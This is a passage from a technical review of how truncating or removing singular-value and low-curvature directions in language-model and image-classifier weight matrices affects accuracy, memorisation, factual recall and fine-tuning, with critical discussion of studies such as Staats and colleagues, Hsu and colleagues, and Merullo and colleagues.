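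By step 14,000, truncation raised the ratio of the right name's average probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For the Madrid prompt, it raised the probability ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3. Truncation also made "the" much less likely relative to the right answer across 20 other factual prompts in three Pythia models.

These results match those from the small network in the order of learning and the effect of truncation, but they are weaker evidence of where the preference for "the" is stored. Chen and colleagues searched for the best edit separately for each task. The best edit was in layer 11 for the names, at 0.8% of full rank, and in layer 16 for Madrid. If the preference were stored in a single layer, one would expect the same layer to be best for both.

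They also tested truncation on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table shows percent accuracy before and after truncating one late feed-forward output matrix to 2% of its rank.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
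| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove misleading distributional associations. But worked examples also show a model what form its answer should take. Truncation may have helped the model use that form when the prompt had few examples, and done only harm once there were enough.

### Common words and facts in real models

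The planted distraction is a single token that never depends on the context. Real models can predict many common words, which are often correct, and more than one part of the model may make these words more likely.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to track these predictions closely, and more of the selected weights were in the first feed-forward layer than in any other. Deleting such sets badly damaged the models. These results agree with Chen and colleagues about the type of layer, since 82.1% of the selected weights in the fully trained model were in feed-forward layers. However, the first layer is at the opposite end of the network from the layer truncated in the Madrid example. The search method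 or the architecture may explain part of this pattern, because Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in an untrained model, although the predictions there were less accurate.

The last layer may favour common words for a different reason. Lv, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that it suppresses correct answers in models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Most of its attention heads attend to the first position in the prompt and add frequent tokens such as "and" and "a". Its feed-forward layer then pushes the prediction towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur. Blocking both effects in GPT-2 small raised the probability of the correct capital city from 5.53% to 25.93%. They interpret the suppression as a hedge, because a confident wrong answer incurs a high loss during training.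 On this account, truncating the last feed-forward layer helps by weakening the hedge. Attention also contributes common words, which doesn't fit a clean split between attention and feed-forward layers.

A larger difference between the small task and real models is the source of the answer. Chen and colleagues class factual recall as reasoning from context because the model must combine a subject with a relation, such as "Madrid" with "is located in". But the prompt does not contain "Spain", so that word has to come from the weights. In the synthetic task, the answer is normally in the sequence, and the network can still access it after losing a whole feed-forward layer.

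Lv and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities. Attention heads carry the country's name to the last position, and one of them already supplies some capitals. A late feed-forward layer then shifts the running total from the country towards its capital. Feed-forward layers in real language models may therefore contribute to both the right answer and the common word that competes with it. That could explain why Sharma and colleagues got better results from truncating a matrix than from removing the whole layer, whereas removal worked best in the synthetic task.

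## Removing one tenth of the singular values at a time, before and after fine-tuning

Truncating a matrix to 1% of its rank removes its intermediate and smallest singular values together, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. In *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) instead removed one tenth of the singular values at a time. In some matrices, the smallest tenth mattered more than tenths with larger values, and it seemed to matter more after fine-tuning than before. The paper, which also contains the lazy-training experiments on image classifiers, was later revised and renamed *Small Singular Values Matter*.

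### Ten groups of equal number

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix from largest to smallest and divided them into ten equal groups. Deleting a single singular value has no noticeable effect on a whole transformer, so they chose one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, and set the same group to zero in every layer. In BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words, each query matrix has 768 singular values, so zeroing one group removes about 77 per layer and more than 900 in total.

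They ran deletion experiments on two models. In Pythia-410m, a smaller relative of Pythia-1B, they measured the rise in perplexity without fine-tuning. In BERT, they measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, after fine-tuning on that task. They also examined the weights of Llama-3.1-8B but deleted nothing from them.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values always raised Pythia's perplexity the most. Staats and colleagues found that deleting the smallest tenth in the feed-forward matrices did more damage than deleting an intermediate tenth. The attention-output matrices were the least sensitive.

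BERT gave similar results. Its accuracy on BoolQ averaged 73.6% over five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values hurt most in every type of matrix, but deleting the smallest tenth in the feed-forward input matrices also caused a large drop. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that had lost all ability to answer the questions could still score 62% by always saying "yes". This leaves a range of only about 12 points for distinguishing mild damage from severe damage.

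Deleting the largest tenth also changes the matrix more than deleting any other tenth, which may partly explain its importance. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this, in which the experimenters delete random directions with the same energy as the deleted components. Staats and colleagues had no such control, but the size of the change cannot explain why the smallest tenth mattered more than an intermediate one, because deleting the smallest tenth changes the matrix less.

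*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) divides the components into ten groups with equal spectral energy, rather than equal numbers of components, and adds random changes along each group's input directions. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced a language model's general abilities, while changes to the bottom three had little effect. The bottom groups each contain many components, and adding noise along a direction is a different test from deleting the component. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the finding about the smallest tenth to trailing components in general.

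### Overlap with the activations

To find out whether the unusual components correspond to anything in the data, Staats and colleagues compared them with the layer's activations, the vectors that enter it. They multiplied each activation vector x by its own transpose, giving the table xxᵀ, and averaged these tables over many inputs and tokens. The eigenvectors of the average, f₁, f₂ and so on, are the main directions of the activations. Since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the overlap of an input singular vector v with these directions is

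O = the largest value of |v · fⱼ| over all j.

In the feed-forward input matrix of BERT's first block, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the components with the largest and smallest singular values. A single direction of the activations therefore accounted for at least a quarter of the squared length of each of these singular vectors. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the overlap would be about 0.12, or about 1.5% of the squared length. Components inside the Marchenko–Pastur range had much smaller overlaps.

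Averaged over BERT's layers, overlaps were high at the small end of the spectrum for the feed-forward input matrices and at the large end for the query and key matrices. The value and attention-output matrices had little overlap anywhere, and their spectra stayed close to those of random matrices. Staats and colleagues take this as a sign that these two types are trained lazily. However, their lazily trained image classifier was unusually fragile, so this interpretation does not easily explain why the attention-output matrices were the least sensitive in Pythia.

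The overlap measure ignores how large the activations are along the matching direction, so high overlap does not imply importance. A singular vector that matches a direction in which the activations are almost zero would score as highly as one that matches the direction in which they are largest. Predicting the damage from a deletion also requires the eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the activations along each direction.

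BERT's activations have a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Staats and colleagues think these come mostly from positional encoding, which encodes each token's position and is present in every input. If the smallest components line up with the direction of one of these large eigenvalues, the matrix may have learned to weaken a strong signal that carries little information about the text. Some of the damage from deleting these components could then come from a constant shift in the layer's output, which Xu's method of substituting the average would avoid.

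### Why the shape of the matrix matters

Even the smallest singular values can be well above zero when a matrix has more rows than columns. BERT's feed-forward input matrices are 3,072 by 768, so q is 0.25. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a random matrix of this shape lie between 0.5 and 1.5 in noise units, so the smallest component scales its input by a third as much as the largest does. In a square random matrix, the range is 0 to 2, and the smallest components shrink their input to almost nothing.

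By the same law, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3.3% of the spectral energy in the 3,072-by-768 matrix but only about 0.08% in a square one. Deleting that tenth therefore removes about 40 times as large a share of the 3,072-by-768 matrix's energy.

Because the lower edge is above zero, training can produce outliers below 0.5 as well as above 1.5. Staats and colleagues found both kinds in BERT's first block. A square random matrix has no gap between zero and the lower edge, so a singular value that training has reduced looks like an ordinary small one.

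Matrix shape cannot be the whole explanation, though. BERT's key matrices are square, and their smallest components also have singular vectors that fail the randomness test. Deleting those components had no significant effect on BoolQ but lowered accuracy on WiC, the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Staats and colleagues conclude that BoolQ does not use what these components learned in pretraining. Without the WiC result, that explanation would have been hard to test, because one could attribute any failed prediction to the choice of task. In the final version of the paper, they added a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones.

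### Deletion before and after fine-tuning

In a further test on BERT, Staats and colleagues deleted the same tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. They did this either before or after fine-tuning the pretrained model on BoolQ, and ran each version with five random seeds.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than the variation between seeds, but deleting it afterward significantly reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential of the ten. Staats and colleagues concluded in 2024 that fine-tuning mainly affects the smallest singular values and their vectors.

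The experiment does not establish this, because fine-tuning after a deletion lets the network adapt. Suppose a later layer could use either of two features to answer BoolQ questions, and one of them depends on the smallest components. If those components are deleted before fine-tuning, the network will learn to use the other feature and accuracy will barely drop. Deleting them after fine-tuning will make the network fail if it has come to rely on the feature that depends on them. The components could be the same in both cases, with nothing from fine-tuning stored in them, just as the image classifier with frozen random layers needed components that stored nothing it had learned.

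BERT's weights also changed very little in fine-tuning. The spectra stayed nearly the same, and the results of the randomness test changed slightly, only for vectors with small or intermediate singular values. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning therefore removed much the same material as deleting it afterward, so adaptation more likely explains the difference than new information in that tenth. This is not conclusive, because small changes in the weights can still affect a network's answers.

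Staats and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed weak directions of the activations instead of components of the weights. Removing these directions before fine-tuning did no harm, but removing them afterwards did more harm than removing some of the stronger groups. The order therefore matters for more than small singular values. Briefly fine-tuning the network again after the later removal would be a simple way to check what it had lost. If accuracy recovered quickly, the network had probably lost an input it relied on, and not much of what it had learned about the task.

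### Does the order explain the conflict with rank reduction?

Staats and colleagues used this result to reconcile two earlier findings. Sharma and colleagues had improved language models by deleting trailing components, but Hsu and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on compression, had found such components important. According to Xu, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT to judge how similar sentences are, and found that deleting the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values hurt performance as much as deleting the second-largest tenth. Staats and colleagues propose that the findings conflict because Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their model before the deletion and Sharma and colleagues did not.

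The proposal fits the order of events in the two studies, but they differ in several other ways.

| Experiment | Model before deletion | Where components were deleted | Trailing part deleted | Training afterwards | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-J and others, pretrained | One feed-forward matrix | Up to 99% | None | Answers to task questions |
| Hsu and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | Every layer | 10% | None | Sentence similarity |
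| Staats and colleagues, deletion first | BERT, pretrained | All matrices except embeddings | 10% | BoolQ | BoolQ accuracy |
| Staats and colleagues, deletion last | BERT, fine-tuned | All matrices except embeddings | 10% | None | BoolQ accuracy |
| Staats and colleagues, Pythia | Pretrained | One matrix type, in all layers | 10% | None | Perplexity |

The table shows a gap in the argument. Deletion was harmless in BERT when fine-tuning followed it, but Sharma and colleagues did no training after truncation, so their procedure matches neither BERT condition. The closest match is the Pythia experiment. That pretrained model received no further training, and the smallest tenth of its feed-forward components still mattered. So small singular values can matter without fine-tuning.

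The choice of measure probably explains more of the conflict. Truncation slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity even as it improved the model's answers about facts, and it raised Pythia's perplexity too. The number of truncated matrices should also matter, since damage can add up across layers, while Sharma and colleagues picked the single matrix whose truncation helped most. A fair test of the proposal would apply the same deletion to one model before and after fine-tuning, with no training after the deletion, and use the same measure both times.

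### The conjecture about alignment

The 2024 version also suggests that removing small singular values from an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developers intend) could undo that training. This remains a conjecture, because Staats and colleagues did not remove singular values from an aligned model. Chen and colleagues truncated a late matrix of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had undergone such training, but scored only its answers to school math problems.

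Staats and colleagues also suggested that rank reduction might improve performance by undoing alignment training, which can make a model worse at some tasks. That cannot explain the gains of GPT-J, which had no alignment training. It also fits poorly with their other explanation, which depends on Sharma and colleagues having used models without fine-tuning.

By May 2025, Staats and colleagues had removed the mention of alignment from their summary of the work. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, still cites them for the claim that removing small singular values can raise perplexity, "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning". They measured perplexity on Pythia without fine-tuning, and their fine-tuning results measured BERT's accuracy.

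### Where fine-tuning changes the weights

Later studies differ on where in the spectrum fine-tuning acts, partly because they measure different things. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor throughout the model, with no special change at either end of the spectrum. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that the leading singular vectors change very little. By contrast, *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, typically changes the weights along the leading directions.

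Fine-tuning may have changed the leading components even if their singular vectors stayed stable, because how far the vectors rotate depends on the gaps between singular values as well as the size of the change, as in Si and colleagues' bound. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 10 and 5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.1 rotates the singular vectors by about 1 degree. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1.00 instead, the same change rotates them by about 44 degrees. Leading singular values are usually far apart and intermediate ones close together, so even a change spread evenly over the matrix would seem to leave the leading vectors alone. The same effect could explain the slight changes Staats and colleagues saw in BERT's smaller components.

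The kind of training also matters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. In Qwen3 models, supervised fine-tuning rotated the leading subspaces much more and changed the singular values noticeably, while reinforcement learning left both almost unchanged. This held even for two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with matched performance on math. Changes were similarly small in two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on human preferences with DPO and SimPO. This is relevant to the conjecture about alignment, but a stable spectrum is compatible both with changes in the trailing components and with small changes across all components.

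Zhu and colleagues also looked at which individual weights changed. They truncated each original matrix and called the weights at the positions of the largest entries in the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these less often than expected by chance. Learning went worst when they trained only the half of the weights with the largest entries in the truncated matrix. Training the other half together with the weights closest to zero worked nearly as well as training all the weights. But changing one entry of a matrix usually affects many singular components, so avoiding the principal weights does not mean that reinforcement learning changes the trailing components.

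Other studies decompose the weight change itself. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that the largest singular value of the weight change grew from about 0.0014 to 0.0170 between steps 31 and 837 of one training run, while many small ones remained. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also finds one large singular value in the changes from reinforcement learning, although that component does not hold most of the energy. The leading component of a change can point along a trailing component of the original matrix, so these results do not show whether the changes align with the largest or smallest singular values of the original matrix.

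The fine-tuning method can also affect which singular directions change. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to them. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA often puts new directions among the ten leading singular vectors, whereas full fine-tuning makes small changes to the existing ones. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work finding that a LoRA variant that starts in the trailing directions can still drift towards the leading ones.

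The most direct evidence comes from undoing fine-tuning in one part of the spectrum at a time. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They then restored the original singular vectors, starting with the leading ones, but kept the fine-tuned singular values. Unlike deleting singular values, this leaves the matrix at full rank.

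Performance on the trained game declined as they restored more of the spectrum, and no narrow band accounted for the decline. They concluded that fine-tuning had spread what the model learned about the task broadly across the spectrum. This counts against the claim that fine-tuning works mainly through the smallest components. On a version of the game with changed card values, restoring the leading directions helped most, and Qwen's score peaked when about 512 of them had been restored.

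The evidence on the changed game is thin. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score from a peak of 19.67% to 17.09%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands, which would make the drop six hands. The paper is also an unfinished draft. Its abstract says the singular vectors rotated at both ends of the spectrum, while the main text describes angles that rise steadily from the leading components to the trailing ones. The calculation used always lists the angles from smallest to largest, so they would appear to rise whichever components had rotated.

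## Removing directions chosen by the inputs or by the loss

Plain truncation ignores a layer's inputs and which output errors affect the network's answer. Other methods use the inputs, the loss or both to choose what to delete. At the same rank, they can preserve far more accuracy, so a network that fails under plain truncation may not need many components.

### Weighting by the inputs

Suppose the aim is to find the matrix W′ of rank k whose outputs are closest, on average, to those of W. Let A be the average of xxᵀ over the layer's input vectors x. This is their covariance matrix, except that nobody has subtracted the mean. Let A^½ be its square root, the symmetric matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself. Then

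average of ‖Wx − W′x‖² = ‖WA^½ − W′A^½‖²,

where the right-hand side adds up the squared entries of the difference. Minimising it is Eckart and Young's problem again, with WA^½ in place of W. The solution is to multiply W by A^½, truncate the product to rank k, and multiply the result by the inverse of A^½.

In the earlier example, two components have singular values of 10 and 1, and their inputs have mean squares of 0.01 and 4. Multiplying each singular value by the root mean square of its input, 0.1 or 2, gives weighted singular values of 1 and 2, which reverses the order. Input-weighted truncation to rank one therefore keeps the second component, which plain truncation would drop.

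The strongest input directions usually do not line up with the singular vectors of W, so the weighting changes the components as well as their order. *DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with a five-by-five matrix of full rank. If its inputs all lie in a particular two-dimensional plane, a rank-two matrix can reproduce every output exactly, even though it is not close to the original matrix. The rest of the original matrix has no effect on those inputs, however large its singular values are.

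Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, instead find the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most and keep only the part of each output along them. This gives the same matrix as input weighting, apart from the treatment of the average output. They replace the deleted part with its average instead of zero, the same correction that Xu made to the unembedding.

One study found that transformer activations are close to low-rank but the weights are not. In the layers it examined in DeiT-B, an image classifier, 90% of the energy lay in a smaller share of dimensions for the outputs than for the weights. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Lillama* (2024) report the same contrast in language models. But the inputs are low-rank only compared with the weights. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025)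 argues that text and images have high-rank embeddings, which make attention matrices incompressible, whereas time series have low-rank embeddings.

### Plain and weighted truncation at equal rank

Chen, Yu and colleagues compared plain and input-weighted truncation on BERT after fine-tuning it on eight language tasks. Without retraining after truncation, the average score fell from 82.8 to 51.0 under plain truncation, but only to 80.6 under input-weighted truncation to the same ranks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the full model scored 90.9, compared with 50.8 after plain truncation and 89.4 after input-weighted truncation. The comparison somewhat favours input weighting, because the researchers chose each matrix's rank according to how much the input-weighted version raised the loss.

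The collapse to 51.0 shows only that the leading singular components were insufficient. Other matrices of the same rank were nearly sufficient, so the tasks did not necessarily need a higher rank. For the same reason, plain truncation alone cannot show that a solution occupies most of a matrix's rank.

Yu and Wu separated the effect of better directions from that of choosing a different rank for each layer. They cut the parameters of the image classifier Swin-B by 33% and those of a language model trained on Wikipedia articles by 20%, without retraining either model.

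| Directions kept | Ranks | Swin-B accuracy | Language model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | Full | 83.5% | 18.7 |
| Leading singular directions | Half in every layer | 74.3% | 29.8 |
| Leading output directions | Half in every layer | 78.2% | 22.6 |
| Leading singular directions | Chosen for each layer | 80.2% | 122.4 |
| Leading output directions | Chosen for each layer | 81.2% | 22.3 |

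In Swin-B, choosing the ranks helped more than changing the directions, but in the language model nearly all of the gain came from the directions. Plain truncation did much worse with the chosen ranks, probably because Yu and Wu had selected them by measuring the damage from deleting output directions, which may differ from the damage that plain truncation does to the same layer.

Plain truncation of ordinary models still often gives poor results without fine-tuning, according to *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). González-Martínez and Liu (2026), in *SLORR*, write that modern models often lose significant accuracy when truncated aggressively. They instead add a training penalty that concentrates each matrix's spectrum. A small step on one version of the penalty enlarges every singular value above a threshold and shrinks the others. The threshold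 is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the sum of the singular values. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, it is 14/6, or about 2.3, so the first grows and the other two shrink. Language models with 135 million and 560 million parameters kept substantially more of their performance after compression when trained with this penalty.

Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025), in *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, also used penalties that make the weights smoother. A classifier trained this way kept up to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after plain truncation removed 70% of its parameters. A modest change in training can therefore move useful structure into the leading components, so results about one network's trailing components may not hold for another network trained on the same data.

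### Weighting by the loss

Input weighting still gives all output errors equal importance. In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) weighted the error in each matrix entry by its estimated effect on the task. Their estimate, based on Fisher information, was the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that entry, averaged over the training examples. Finding the low-rank matrix with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors has no closed-form solution when every entry has its own weight, so they gave all entries that multiply the same input coordinate a shared weight. Scaling the matrix by the square roots of these weights, truncating it and undoing the scaling then solves the problem.

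The simplification brings the method closer to input weighting than its name suggests. The derivative of the loss for a single weight is the input it multiplies times the gradient at the output it feeds. For a layer that processes one vector per example, the shared weight of input coordinate i is therefore

average of xᵢ² × ‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Strong inputs still count for more, and examples on which the loss is sensitive to the layer's output count for more too. The method ignores correlations between inputs, and it does not distinguish harmful output directions from harmless ones.

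Hsu and colleagues kept 33% of the rank in BERT's transformer blocks after fine-tuning the model on each task.

| Average over seven language tasks | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| Fisher-weighted truncation | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| Full model | 84.1 | not applicable |

Retraining narrowed a gap of 16.5 points to 2.1, so the scores of retrained models are weak evidence of which deleted directions the original model used.

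Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration*, took a different approach and bounded the damage without using the loss. If no input to a classifier's final layer is longer than R, truncating that layer to rank k changes the probability of any class by at most

½ × R × σₖ₊₁,

where σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value dropped. The proof has two steps. Truncation changes each class score by at most R × σₖ₊₁, and the softmax function changes a probability by at most half the largest change in any score.

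The bound is informative only when R × σₖ₊₁ is below 2. In the earlier two-by-two classifier, the inputs have length 1 and truncation drops a singular value of 2, so the bound allows a change of 1, the largest possible. The actual change is from 0.88 to 0.50. The bound can be loose because it must hold even for an input that lies entirely along the first dropped direction, while real inputs may have only a small component in that direction. Singular values also fall slowly in some pretrained layers, as Pourkamali-Anaraki shows for VGG19, so a network may have to keep many components before the bound becomes informative.

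### Removing directions of low curvature

Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving a distance d raises the loss by about half the curvature times d². Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted the directions of lowest curvature and tested what the network could no longer do. They used K-FAC, an approximation originally developed to speed up training, and applied it to each feed-forward matrix separately:

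1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and average xxᵀ over the matrix's inputs. The result is A, as before.
2. Sample each next token from the model's own predictions, compute the gradient g of the loss at the matrix's output, and average ggᵀ to get a second table, G. Because the model supplies the tokens, this step needs no labels.
3. Find the main directions of each table. G gives output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, and A gives input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ.
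4. Pair every output direction with every input direction. Each pair defines a rank-one piece uᵢvⱼᵀ with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ, and the matrix contains an amount cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ of it.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the amounts of all the others to zero.

Suppose the output strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 9 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires only the first pair, and keeping 90% requires the first two. Unlike truncation, the procedure can keep any combination of pairs, so the edited matrix may still have full rank.

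Under this approximation, deleting a set of pairs should raise the loss by

½ × sum of λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² over the deleted pairs.

If all the λᵢ equal 1, this is half the error that input-weighted truncation minimises. *AI Engram* (2026) makes that assumption to identify the weights behind a task without computing gradients. Merullo and colleagues use both factors, but they rank pairs by λᵢμⱼ and ignore how much of each pair the matrix contains. Their edit therefore removes rarely used directions, which does not quite minimise the damage for a given number of deletions.

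### Why memorised material should have low curvature

Earlier work had associated memorised examples with *high* curvature, because a small change in the weights can destroy an exact answer. Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with their method by averaging curvature over the data. Suppose one example in 10,000 has a curvature of 1,000 along a direction that no other example uses. That direction's average curvature is only 0.1, so it ranks below a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example.

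Merullo and colleagues write that the directions specific to single examples largely cancel in the average. But squared gradients are never negative, so averaging dilutes them rather than cancelling them. Low curvature therefore indicates that the network rarely uses a direction, whether for a memorised passage or for a skill that seldom appears in the sample. Even for individual examples, curvature is an imperfect sign of memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that curvature with respect to the input can show when an image generator starts to memorise, but does not reflect how often it copies a particular image.

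### Wrong labels and recited text

Merullo and colleagues first tested the method on an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. They edited the feed-forward matrices of its first and last blocks, and compared the result with plain truncation of the same layers to 5% of their rank.

| | Wrong labels reproduced | Mislabelled images given their true class | Accuracy on new images |
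|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Plain truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

This test scores the mislabelled images separately, which Staats and colleagues' experiments on label noise did not do. After the edits, the network assigned most of these images to their true class, so the edits removed the memorised answers and left the rule largely intact. Plain truncation removed just as many wrong labels but preserved the rule less well. Neither edit undid all the damage, since a network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images.

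The text experiments used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and passages that it could continue word for word. The curvature edit changed two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of their curvature. The experiments compared this edit with plain truncation and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to delete.

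| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature directions removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Plain truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Curvature had no clear advantage over the plain SVD on this model. In a 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit did better on quotations, leaving 27.7% intact compared with 39.6% after plain truncation.

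A small amount of damage can stop exact recitation. The training passages required 48 correct tokens in a row, so if each token independently had a 93% chance of staying correct after the edit, only about 3% of the passages would still be recited in full. The quotations required only eight tokens, which makes the two columns hard to compare. The rise in perplexity corresponds to a drop of about 17% in the typical probability of the correct next token, far more than in Sharma and colleagues' edits. Merullo and colleagues report no random edit of equal size, but BalancedSubnet is a partial control because it raised perplexity slightly more and still left most quotations intact. A general decline in prediction is therefore probably not enough to explain the loss of quotations.

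### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The curvature edit did not affect other abilities equally. The table shows percent accuracy on some of the tasks Merullo and colleagues tested.

| Task | Before | Low-curvature directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
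| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The two trivia rows are the most useful comparison because they test the same kind of question. Accuracy fell by 13 points when the model had to supply the fact and by 4 points when it could read the fact. In one math problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues summarise math tasks as keeping 66% to 74% of their original accuracy, although multi-step arithmetic kept only 40%.

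The improvements in reasoning are less convincing. The scores on Boolean expressions are consistent with a test of 250 questions, which would make the gain 12 questions. In the example Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model still evaluates "False or not True" as true, and it reaches the right final answer only because it also replaces an "or" with an "and". It is safer to conclude that the edit did little harm to performance on these tasks.

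Arithmetic may depend on low-curvature directions because the model memorised sums, or because exact calculation needs specialised mechanisms that ordinary text rarely uses. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish these explanations. Recomputing the curvature on text full of calculations would help. If arithmetic then survived the edit, the directions it uses had ranked low because of the text chosen to measure curvature, not because of a fixed property of the weights.

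The effect on factual recall similarly depends on how common the facts are. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model. Sharma and colleagues reported that truncation mainly helps with rare facts. The two findings need not conflict, since the edits removed different directions from different models, but together they rule out the simple claim that deleting weak directions uncovers rare knowledge.

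Other researchers write new information into low-curvature directions, which they treat as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to these directions to protect a model's general abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same and shows that, under K-FAC, the harm to preserved abilities is at most half the highest curvature allowed times the squared size of the change. This bound covers only the data used to measure the curvature. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic and uncommon facts could be at risk if those data contain few examples of them.

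### Learning the components instead of calculating them

All of these methods delete the same directions for every input. A network that uses different parts of a matrix for different inputs needs a more flexible test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one components whose sum approximates each weight matrix. The components need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. A second network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is at each token. Training penalises the number of necessary components and requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unnecessary ones is partly or fully removed.

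This rule is stricter than a single truncation. Suppose component P adds 3 to a word's score and component Q subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so truncation would make it seem that neither matters. But deleting either one alone changes the score by 3, so the stricter rule counts both as necessary. The rule also covers backups. If either of two components is enough on its own, at least one must count as necessary. For ten supposedly unnecessary components, there are 1,024 combinations of complete deletions, and truncation tests only one.

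Thousands of components have too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues sampled some at random and searched for others that did as much damage as possible. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its 24 decomposed matrices have 18,432 singular components in total, while the learned decomposition used about 10,000 components. On average, 205 of those were necessary at any one token.

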